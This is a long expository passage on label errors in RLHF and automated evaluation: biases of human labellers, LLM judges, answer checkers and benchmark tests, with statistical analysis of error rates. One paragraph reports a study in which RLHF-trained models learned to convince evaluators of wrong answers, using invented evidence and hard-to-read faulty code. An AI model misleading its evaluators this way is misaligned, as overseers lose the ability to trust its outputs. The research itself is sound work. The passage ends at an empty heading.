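Errors that occur because labellers can't see enough are systematic, and training tends to uncover the false positives among them. A robot trying many movements will at some point put its gripper in front of the ball by accident, and a labeller who mistakes this for a grasp will approve it. The approval makes the movement more common, so labellers see more clips of it and approve those too. False negatives don't spread this way, because if a real grasp looked like a failure from some angle, the robot would do it less often.

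### Beliefs about what the agent can do

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that many preference labels contain a forecast of how well the trained agent will perform. Suppose a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A labeller should prefer the cliff road if they expect the trained car to steer perfectly, and the inland road if they expect it to make mistakes. On their account, the labeller should forecast the best driving the agent could achieve after training on labels for the available pairs, rather than perfect driving.

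The consequences were first simulated on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal in one corner and two cliff squares on the edge. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and the simulated labeller assumed a rate that could be wrong. When the agent moved at random half the time, the average return was −8.45 if the labeller assumed perfect control and −7.36 if the labeller assumed the true rate. Excessive caution also lowered the return. When the agent had perfect control, the return fell from 7.92 to 3.49 if the labeller assumed 10 per cent random moves. But the correct assumption wasn't always best. When the agent did make 10 per cent random moves, the return was 3.11 if the labeller assumed perfect control and 1.47 if the labeller assumed the true rate.

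The researchers then tested whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The final analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

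People who had seen the crash video gave more cautious preferences than people who had seen the good driving video (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study is decent evidence that a developer's introductory video can change labels, but weaker evidence about the beliefs labellers hold without one.

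These errors are systematic. Labellers who overestimate the agent wrongly approve risky behaviour, and those who underestimate it wrongly reject efficient behaviour. If all the labellers see the same misleading demonstration, they are likely to err in the same direction.

### Pay that rewards speed

Liu, Yi and colleagues paid three postgraduates $0.05 per example to judge their models' outputs. They expected each example to take 20 seconds, which comes to $9 an hour. Someone who spent a full minute on each example would have earned $3 an hour. Nothing in the paper suggests that these labellers rushed, but anyone paid per example earns less per hour by taking time to check claims, and is usually paid the same whether or not the label is correct.

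A rushed worker who clicks without reading makes random errors, while one who reads only the opening lines makes systematic errors in favour of answers with good openings. Developers use attention checks to catch workers who don't read at all. In the driving study, attention and quality checks reduced 259 participants to 146, but the checks were strict. They kept only participants who strongly preferred obviously good driving and reported extreme confidence in that preference. The 44 per cent who were removed therefore can't all have been careless.

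Workers can also save time by giving the task to a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and workers have more reason to cheat when writing a summary than when choosing between A and B. But they face the same temptation when a task asks for written reasons or corrections. The resulting "human" labels reflect the model's preferences, so their errors are systematic and include false positives for whatever the model overrates.

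### Estimates of how many labels are wrong

Preference datasets rarely come with an independent record of the correct answers, so researchers estimate their error rates by comparing the labels with something else. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, an automatic tool for finding suspicious labels, over five public datasets. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared human preferences about a simulated robot hand with the reward programmed for the task. With the two studies of HH-RLHF already described, they give these figures for human labels:

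| Dataset | Labels compared with | Source | Labels in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HelpSteer** | Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues | 3.58% |
| **HH-RLHF** | Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues | 38.97% |
| **SHP** | Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues | 47.77% |
| **HH-RLHF** | GPT-4 | Liu, Yi and colleagues | 28.8% |
| **HH-RLHF** | Majority of eight reward models | Yeh and colleagues | 25.8% |
| **Robot hand, pen-cloned** | Task reward | Yang and colleagues | 55% |
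| **Robot hand, pen-human** | Task reward | Yang and colleagues | 60% |

Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that did not train on that example, and flags labels that conflict with a confident prediction. Pan and colleagues call the share of examples flagged an "estimated noise ratio". They describe these examples only as potentially noisy, and no person checked them.

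The gap between HelpSteer and the other two human-labelled datasets may come largely from the format of the data. HelpSteer's labellers rated individual responses, while HH-RLHF's labels are comparisons and SHP's come from comparing the votes that Reddit users gave to different comments. But Pan and colleagues' method takes one response at a time. They count 321,600 examples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, which suggests that they split each pair into a "good" response and a "bad" one.

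That split can create apparent errors where none exist. For example, one pair might contain two poor answers to a hard question and another two excellent answers to an easy one, with the better answer correctly recorded as the winner in each. A classifier that sees each answer alone should call both poor answers bad and both excellent answers good. It would then conflict with two of the four labels, those of the poor answer that won and the excellent answer that lost, although both comparisons are correct.

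Another result makes it implausible that 39 per cent of HH-RLHF's labels are random errors. Yeh and colleagues trained a model on the original dataset, and it predicted 72 per cent of the labels in the test set. If 39 per cent of those labels were random errors, even a model that chose correctly on every pair would match only 61 per cent. By the same reasoning, at most about 28 per cent of the labels can be random errors. This limit doesn't apply to systematic errors, because a model can learn to predict them.

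Liu, Yi and colleagues asked GPT-4 four times which answer in each pair was better. They kept a pair if at least three of the four verdicts agreed. GPT-4 reversed the human label in 20,938 of the 72,652 training pairs they kept. They removed 3,604 pairs, mostly because the verdicts split two against two.

Among the pairs kept from each test set, the reversal rate was 24 per cent for helpfulness comparisons between answers from an early model and 45 per cent for comparisons collected later, while Anthropic was updating its models with feedback. The later answers may have been closer in quality, which would have made them harder for both GPT-4 and the human labellers to rank.

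The rate for the harmlessness comparisons was 38 per cent, but for these GPT-4 and the human labellers had different instructions. GPT-4's prompt told it to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas Anthropic had collected the two kinds of judgement separately. A cautious refusal could reasonably win on harmlessness alone but lose when helpfulness also counts. The prompt template also always listed the answer preferred by humans first, so any bias GPT-4 had towards the first or second answer would have distorted the count.

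Yeh and colleagues chose eight high-scoring reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and counted how many agreed with each human label. All eight agreed with the label on 37.07 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs, between one and three agreed on 18.66 per cent, and none agreed on 7.11 per cent. The last two groups together make up the "over 25%" in the paper's abstract.

The human relabelling gives some support to the unanimous verdicts. The three people agreed with the original label more often when more reward models agreed with it. In the group where no reward model agreed with the original label, the researchers looked at the pairs where most of the people also disagreed with it, and judged 64 per cent of those labels to be plain mistakes. Even if that share held for the whole group, its plain mistakes would make up less than 5 per cent of the dataset. This estimate is rough, because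 the sample from the group was only 40 pairs and other groups contain mistakes too, but it suggests that plain mistakes are much rarer than "over 25%" implies.

The eight reward models are also not independent of one another. Yeh and colleagues mention UltraFeedback as typical training data for such models, and its ratings come from GPT-4, so unanimous agreement among the eight may partly reflect GPT-4's preferences. For the same reason, the similarity between the 25.8 and 28.8 per cent figures is weak evidence that either is right. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may not match true human preferences.

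People compared short stretches of movement in which a simulated robot hand manipulated a pen. Yang and colleagues counted how often the preferred stretch earned less from the programmed reward than the other one. People's choices conflicted with the reward more often than random choices would, which is about half the time.

Yang and colleagues call the labels "exceptionally noisy", but their method, trained on these labels, scored 70.2 on one task and 89.0 on the other, which they describe as strong performance. If the labels had really favoured the clip that was worse at the task more often than the better one, a method that followed them should have struggled. People may have been judging something real that the reward over a short clip misses, such as whether the hand had a stable grip. Or the method may not have relied much on the labels, because for the pen tasks it also had a term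 for imitating the recorded movements. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

### Why disagreement is not an error rate

Suppose every pair has a correct answer. Humans get it wrong at a rate h, a judge such as GPT-4 gets it wrong at a rate j, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = h × (1 − j) + j × (1 − h)

If the disagreement is 25 per cent, the human error rate depends heavily on the quality of the judge:

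| Judge's error rate | Implied human error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 25% | 0% |

Human and model errors are also probably not independent. If people and reward models both favour long answers, they will agree on many wrong labels, and those errors won't show up as disagreements. In an extreme case, humans could be wrong on 30 per cent of pairs and the model on 20 per cent, with humans sharing all of the model's mistakes. The two would then disagree on only 10 per cent of pairs. The disagreement rate is neither a maximum nor a minimum for the human error rate.

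A task reward can also be a faulty standard, because it is the designers' attempt to write the target as a formula. When a person's choice conflicts with it, the mistake may be in the formula rather than the choice.

### Agreement between labellers

Early studies of RLHF on language models reported how often people agreed with one another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reported that OpenAI's labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons between summaries, while the researchers agreed with each other on only 73 per cent. The InstructGPT paper of 2022 reported 73 per cent agreement among the labellers who produced its training data, and 77 per cent among a separate group who had not. In the HH study of the same year, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time.

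If every comparison had a correct answer, and two people made independent mistakes at the same rate e, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². One can solve this for e:

| Agreement | Implied error rate per person |
|---|---|
| 77% | 13% |
| 73% | 16% |
| 63% | 24% |

Differences in taste make the error rates implied by labeller disagreement too high, and shared mistakes make them too low. But the disagreement helps to explain why a reward model that predicts 72 per cent of human labels may be close to the best achievable on such data.

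These figures are early, but later datasets don't show an obvious improvement. *Diverging Preferences* found low agreement in both of the 2024 datasets it examined. The three people who relabelled HH-RLHF pairs for Yeh and colleagues reached only fair to moderate agreement, although they had more options and had to explain their choices. These later results are kappas, which are not directly comparable with the earlier percentages. Chatbot answers have also improved since 2020, and two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one, so agreement could stay flat even if labellers were becoming more careful.

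### Wrong answers that people approve

Measuring human error properly requires questions with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, then compared their verdicts with the true answers. The outputs were answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems, and they came from models before and after RLHF.

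RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the tests people thought to try.

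The people in this study had limited time, and would presumably have caught more of the mistakes with unlimited time, but paid labellers usually have limited time too. Only the outputs were different, so the change didn't come from anyone becoming more careless. A developer who measures labellers' error rate on one model's answers therefore can't assume it will be the same for the next model, particularly if the next model has trained on those labellers' approval.

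## How automated labellers go wrong

Automated labellers avoid the errors that people make when they are tired or rushed. They make other errors, which depend on whether the labeller is a language model, a rule that compares answers, or a set of software tests.

### Language models as judges

To label a preference pair, a developer gives a language model the prompt and two responses, marked A and B, in a template that asks which response is better. The template tells the model to state its verdict in a fixed form, which a short program then looks for in the output. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as judges this way on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. People had already compared each pair for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with ties allowed. Some of the models' labels were lost because the program did not recover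 a verdict from the output. It recovered every verdict from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 63 per cent of those expected from Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also came closest to the human labels, matching 68.8 per cent of them. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 66.0 per cent, largely because people recorded a tie in 95 per cent of the safety comparisons. The gap was wider on macro-F1, which gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones: Gemini scored 49.4 and the most-common-label rule 28.3.

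Automated judges tend to prefer whichever response comes first. The usual test is to ask the judge again with the two responses swapped. If it picks the first response both times, its choice depended on the order. Counting how often a judge picks response A isn't enough, because A may be better more often. The people who labelled PRIMEAPE, for example, chose A in 58 to 64 per cent of judgements, leaving out ties, on every criterion except safety. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of speech models, put Gemini 2.5 Pro's lean towards the first response at 4.7 per cent, while people leaned very slightly towards the second.

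Suppose a judge picks the first response in 20 pairs out of 100 regardless of content. If the developer lists the responses in random order, about ten of those labels will be wrong, but the errors will be random, unrelated to anything about the responses. They become systematic if the order follows a pattern, for example if one model's answers always come first. The developer can find all 20 pairs by asking the judge about every pair in both orders, and then drop them or record them as ties, but this doubles the number of calls to the judge.

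Swapping the answers' positions doesn't correct for length bias, since a long answer is long in either position. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. *MTalk-Bench* reports a length bias of 17.3 per cent for language models and 12.9 per cent for people. Using people as the baseline allows for longer answers sometimes being better, but it also hides any length bias that people and judges share. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers matched long responses with unrelated questions and some judges still scored them highly.

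Ansari and colleagues' own study is about judges that favour their own answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the authors' names. A judge that ranks its own answer first may be right to do so, so the researchers compared the ranks that different judges gave the same answer:

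self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, and the mean gap across models was 1.22 places. The gap persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and it shrank by only about 0.09 places when they revealed which model wrote each answer. It was roughly half as large in longer simulated consultations.

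The measure cancels out the quality of the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model that wrote the answer or the other judges ranked it correctly. Not all judges overrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) found that on one benchmark some models underrated their own answers by as much as 38 per cent, while others overrated them by up to 90 per cent.

Models likely favour their own writing partly because it is familiar. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text they find easy to predict, and a model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict. A judge may also favour an answer because it shares the writer's mistakes. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may put it in an answer and then, as the judge, mark that answer correct. This would be a systematic false positive, and hiding which model wrote the answer wouldn't prevent it.

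Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking automated judges for written reasons did not consistently bring their verdicts closer to human ones. They also found that the judges could give reasons that fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed with both.

### Rules that check answers

To check the answer to a mathematics problem, a program can extract the final answer from a response, tidy up the text and compare it with a reference answer. It can make mistakes when its rules fail to match two equivalent expressions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672 to a probability problem, although this exactly equals the reference answer of 448/15625. Over 500 problems, this checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none.

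Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found the same pattern in three widely used checkers. More than 99 per cent of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, and more than 40 per cent on general science questions. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

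Even if a checker kept rejecting 14 per cent of correct answers, its rejections would become less informative as models improved. If it also rejects every wrong answer, and a model answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly, it rejects 57 answers, of which 7 are correct. When the model answers 90 correctly, the checker rejects about 23, and more than half of those are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5 per cent were correct.

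Many of these failures have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known correct answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites, counting only the forms each is meant to handle. For the default version of one popular checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures. Adding a full stop could turn an accepted answer into a rejected one. These percentages show how much the acceptance of correct answers depends on the choice of checker, which researchers seldom report. They are not error rates for training, because models don't produce all the rewritten forms equally often.

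Rules can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers allows a number to differ from the reference by 0.01 per cent, presumably to forgive rounding. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer from 10,000 up, where an error of one is within the tolerance. If the correct answer were one million, it would accept anything within 100 of it. A program that compares only final answers also approves correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which are false positives if the designers want sound reasoning. Mistakes in the reference answers also cause labelling errors in any checker that uses them.

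Developers sometimes use a language model to recognise equivalent answers that the rules miss, but how well this works depends on the model. On the 500 problems mentioned above, one language model wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168, an error rate of about half. In one case, it accepted a response that had miscopied the sum and left its answer boxes empty, although the correct answer was −50. But when Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare answers with references, its agreement with human judgements across 1,000 examples had a kappa of 0.93.

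Gupta and Joshi conclude that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. They give exceptions, including a reward model that rejected 39 per cent of correct responses and accepted only 2 per cent of incorrect ones.

### Software tests

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks built from real bugs and feature requests in public code. A model receives the description of an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change called a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. Programmers wrote most of these tests to confirm their own fixes, so a different fix that works equally well can fail them. The benchmarks are used to evaluate models, but tests used as a training reward produce labels in the same way.

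SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that experts had screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, in which at least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details. One problem asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests failed any patch without a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. One set of tests covered three separate bugs, although the model had been told about only one.

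OpenAI chose those 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are bound to be common in such a group, so 59.4 per cent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That percentage amounts to about 82 problems, which would be 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 if none of the others had the same fault.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 problems. They showed two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each problem's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. For 23 per cent of the problems, both models judged the tests too strict. The 30 best coding systems solved 31 per cent of these problems on average and 88 per cent of the rest. The researchers then had a model loosen the strict tests, and 61 per cent of 2,186 patches that had failed the original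 tests now passed. Some of those patches may have passed because the new tests were too lenient, since 29 per cent of failed patches also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither language model had flagged.

The evaluation organisation METR found fewer wrongly rejected patches. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of the original projects reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one. With so few issues, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19 per cent. The studies also measure different things, because a test can be too strict even when the patches that failed it were wrong for other reasons.

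Tests that check too little produce false positives. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests and found 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient, although 93 engineers had helped screen the set. METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed, after adjusting for the maintainers' 68 per cent acceptance rate for the original human fixes. Some of these patches didn't work or broke other code, but others were rejected for poor style. For the patches rejected for style, a pass is a wrong label only if the label is meant to show that maintainers would accept the code, rather than that the code works.

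OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the 731), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The figure would be higher if the filter missed any broken tasks.

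Some of these tasks instead accept incorrect work because their tests check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. An independent audit of 100 random tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found it to be the most common problem. The audit also found a task whose tests require a bug. The programmers had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark uses the tests from before they corrected it, so a model fails if it implements the operator correctly.

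### The same mistake every time

If a person makes random mistakes on 10 per cent of examples, a developer can reduce the error rate to 2.8 per cent by collecting three labels for each example and taking the majority. This does not correct the checker that rejects 0.028672, because it will reject that answer every time, along with similar answers throughout the dataset. Comparing its repeated labels would not reveal the error, since they would all agree.

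Language models occasionally change their verdicts when given the same task again. When Aggarwal and Hu ran their two judges a second time with identical instructions, the verdict changed on 6 of 138 problems. Rerunning the judges would catch unstable verdicts like these, but not a consistent preference for long answers or for the judge's own style.

Adding different judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of every two judges have the same correlation ρ, then n judges are worth this many independent ones:

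n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models were worth about two independent votes, which by this formula would mean a correlation of about 0.44. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges had a macro-F1 score of 48.9, slightly below that of the best single judge.

Human labellers can also share a mistake, for example when they all watch a robot through the same badly placed camera. But a group of people usually includes someone with different knowledge or habits, whose disagreement can alert the developer. A single program labelling a million examples provides no such warning. A program with 95 per cent overall accuracy could mislabel every example of one kind and label all the others correctly.

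Consistent errors have the advantage that a developer who finds one can correct it everywhere. If a full stop causes rejections, the developer can change the rule and run the checker over the whole dataset again. They can't do the same for the errors of a thousand people who each misread the instructions differently.

### Judges trained on human labels

A judge may be a reward model trained directly on human preferences or a language model whose earlier training used them. Either can learn the human labellers' systematic errors and make them more often than the labellers did.

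Suppose labellers compare concise answers with padded ones that are slightly worse, and choose the padded answer 60 per cent of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score the padded answers 0.41 points higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the developer then labels new pairs of this kind by choosing whichever answer the reward model scores higher, the padded answer will win every time, and the error rate will rise from 60 to 100 per cent.

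Training a reward model can average out random label errors. If labellers recognise the better answer but choose the worse one by mistake 10 per cent of the time, the reward model scores the better answer 2.2 points higher and always picks it. A judge trained on human labels can therefore be more accurate than the labellers where their errors were random, and less accurate where most of them shared a bias.

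Real reward models don't fit each kind of pair separately, so a bias learned from one kind can also affect others. A model that has learned to score longer answers higher on subjects the labellers didn't understand may do the same on subjects where the labellers judged well.

Automated labellers share some measured biases with people, which is consistent with the models having learned them from human preference labels. *MTalk-Bench* found that people and language models both favour longer answers, and that the models do so more strongly. *Play Favorites* cites a study that found several of the same faults in both, including deference to authority and a failure to notice misinformation. Neither result proves that the faults came from preference labels, since the models could also have learned them from ordinary text or from the example answers used in earlier training.

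Errors can spread further when one model's labels are used to train another. For example, developers can train a reward model on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, then use that reward model to label more data. If GPT-4's ratings favour its own style, the reward model could learn that preference and pass it on to models whose developers never used GPT-4 as a judge.

### The case for automated labels

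Careful human labelling is slow and expensive. PRIMEAPE's labellers earned $25 an hour on average and spent about 12 minutes on each pair, which comes to $5 a pair. At that rate, labelling 300,000 pairs would cost $1.5 million and take 60,000 hours. A simple choice between two answers takes less time than PRIMEAPE's five judgements with written reasons, but labelling that many pairs would still be expensive. Xin's audit, by contrast, produced 307,420 verdicts on five computers without specialised AI chips.

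An automated labeller can also judge every response the policy produces during training, including those that people never see. It can run a program to see whether it works, whereas a person in a hurry might only read the code.

On some tasks, automated labels are more accurate than crowd workers' labels. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) checked both against trained annotators' labels on tasks such as identifying a tweet's topic. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average, at around a thirtieth of the cost. Preference labels are harder to check against a standard, but Lee and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained some models on human preference labels and others on automated ones, and people rated the results about equally on summarising and helpful dialogue.

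More recent models can do work that used to require experts. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, the two judges together flagged 89 per cent of the problems that human audits had found to have overly strict tests, and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of those known to be fair. The 4 per cent may understate how often the judges flag fair problems, because the researchers chose fair examples that nearly all the leading coding systems solve, and these should be the easiest to recognise as fair.

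Estimates of noise in preference datasets are weaker evidence. Using Cleanlab, Pan and colleagues flagged 6.1 per cent of the labels in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, as suspicious. That is far below their figures for the human-labelled HH-RLHF and SHP, though above their figure for HelpSteer. But Cleanlab's classifier can learn the patterns in GPT-4's systematic errors, so it would miss many of them.

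## Whether a large and varied set of labels can be free of errors

In his 2022 exchange with Turner, Wentworth accepted that designers might label diamonds without mistakes. He thought this would still be difficult if the set had to be reasonably large and diverse, and he considered it obvious that labellers would make mistakes about human values. The effect of variety is harder to calculate than the effect of size, which is mostly arithmetic. The best evidence on variety comes from experts who rechecked sets that other experts had already checked.

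### The chance of a perfect set

Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that all N labels are correct is (1 − e)^N:

| Error rate | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.004% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| **0.1%** | 37% | 0.005% | effectively 0 |
| **0.01%** | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| **0.001%** | 99% | 90% | 37% |

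A set of N labels, each with error rate e, has a reasonable chance of being perfect only if the expected number of errors, N × e, is about one or less. An error rate of 0.1 per cent would be far lower than the 13 to 24 per cent implied by the agreement of the people who compared summaries and chatbot answers in the early RLHF studies.

Real mistakes often come in clusters, because a labeller who misunderstands one kind of example will get every example of that kind wrong. For the same average number of errors, clustering makes an error-free set more likely, but a set with any errors usually has more of them. Suppose the errors in 10,000 labels still average ten, but come in batches of 100. A set then contains 0.1 batches on average, and about 90 per cent of sets have no errors. Most of the others contain 100 wrong labels of the same kind, which is a systematic error.

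### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The obvious remedy is to ask several people about each example. If five labellers each err 5 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is 116 errors in 100,000 labels. With eleven labellers the expected number is 0.6, so the set would have a better than even chance of having no errors. The last column below shows what happens if every labeller mislabels the same 1 per cent of items and the rest are as before.

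| Labellers per item | Expected errors in 100,000, all independent | Expected errors if 1% of items fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5,000 | 5,950 |
| **3** | 725 | 1,718 |
| **5** | 116 | 1,115 |
| **11** | 0.6 | 1,001 |

Labelling 100,000 items eleven times each takes 1.1 million judgements, which would cost $5.5 million at PRIMEAPE's rate of $5 a pair. Those judgements would not correct the labels on the 1,000 items that every labeller gets wrong. If those items are zirconias and the labellers work by eye, one person with a suitable instrument would help more than the other ten labellers.

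Majority voting reduces errors on items that most labellers get right, but increases them on items that most get wrong. If each labeller independently has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of five is wrong 68 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven 75 per cent. When all the labellers make the same mistake, the vote is unanimous, so the wrong label looks like one of the most reliable in the set. Statistical models that give more weight to skilled labellers can overturn a wrong majority, but only if at least one labeller gave the correct label.

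### What an audit can show

Suppose an auditor checks n labels at random and finds no faults. If the true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, the auditor needs this chance to be 5 per cent or less, which works out at

n ≈ 3 / p

An audit that finds no errors in 300 labels supports only the claim that fewer than 1 per cent of the full set are wrong. Confirming an error rate below 1 in 100,000 requires auditing about 300,000 labels and finding no errors.

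This calculation applies to a labelling process that could produce labels indefinitely. Designers with a finished set of 100,000 labels need at most 100,000 checks, but they need nearly that many to be confident that the set has no errors. If the set contains one error, an auditor who checks 95,000 labels has a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and one who checks 10,000 has a 10 per cent chance.

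Both calculations assume that the auditor never errs. An auditor who wrongly objects to one correct label in 1,000 would raise 300 false alarms in 300,000 labels, and someone more reliable would have to check each one. An auditor who shares the labellers' mistakes is worse, because the audit would find none of those mistakes, however many the set contains.

Repeated cleaning has the same problem. Suppose a set of 100,000 labels contains 5,000 errors, and each pass corrects 80 per cent of the remaining errors but also spoils one correct label in 10,000. The number of errors falls to about 1,010 after one pass and 212 after two, then levels off at 12 or 13, because each pass introduces about ten new errors. The set never becomes clean, even though the auditors can see every error in this example.

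### ImageNet and the "platinum" benchmarks

A benchmark's answer key is also a set of labels, and researchers have examined some answer keys much more closely than most training data.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, was for years a standard test of image recognition. Its creators used an automated search to find images for each class, then showed people one image with one proposed label and asked whether the label was valid. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces many systematic errors to this procedure. The instructions told people to ignore other objects in the picture, so anyone who saw a hammer among several tools would correctly approve "hammer". Asking more people the same narrow question would have produced the same answer. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) gives an example like this, in which a better description also includes a screwdriver,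 a power drill and a carpenter's kit. ImageNet also had separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which even careful labellers could not have told apart.

Label errors are common in other datasets too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, had people check them, and estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues still listed wrong labels, overlapping classes and duplicate images, and noted that these faults had become more apparent as models became more accurate.

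*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to build "platinum benchmarks", sets on which a perfect score would be possible. The researchers took questions from fifteen older benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered, had several models answer each one, and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected the benchmark's answer if that was the only problem, and dropped the question if it was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

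| Kind of question | Examined | Dropped | Answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics (six sets)** | 1,312 | 76 | 7 |
| **Logic puzzles (three sets)** | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| **Reading a table (one set)** | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| **Reading comprehension (three sets)** | 750 | 193 | 16 |
| **What a pronoun refers to (one set)** | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| **Questions about photographs (one set)** | 600 | 352 | not counted |

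Some of the faults were in very easy material. One problem stated that "you" had 14 bags of cookies and then asked how many bags there were, but the answer key gave 2. The high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, were among the cleanest. The researchers dropped two of 270, including one about a curve "given parametrically by the equations" that left out the equations.

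The researchers found no faults in two of the three sets of logic puzzles, each with 200 questions. This is the study's strongest evidence for error-free labels. But by the 3/n rule, finding no faults in 200 questions rules out only an error rate above about 1.5 per cent for questions of that kind. Vendrow and colleagues also point out that their counts are minimums, because they did not inspect questions for which every model gave the answer in the key.

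### Humanity's Last Exam

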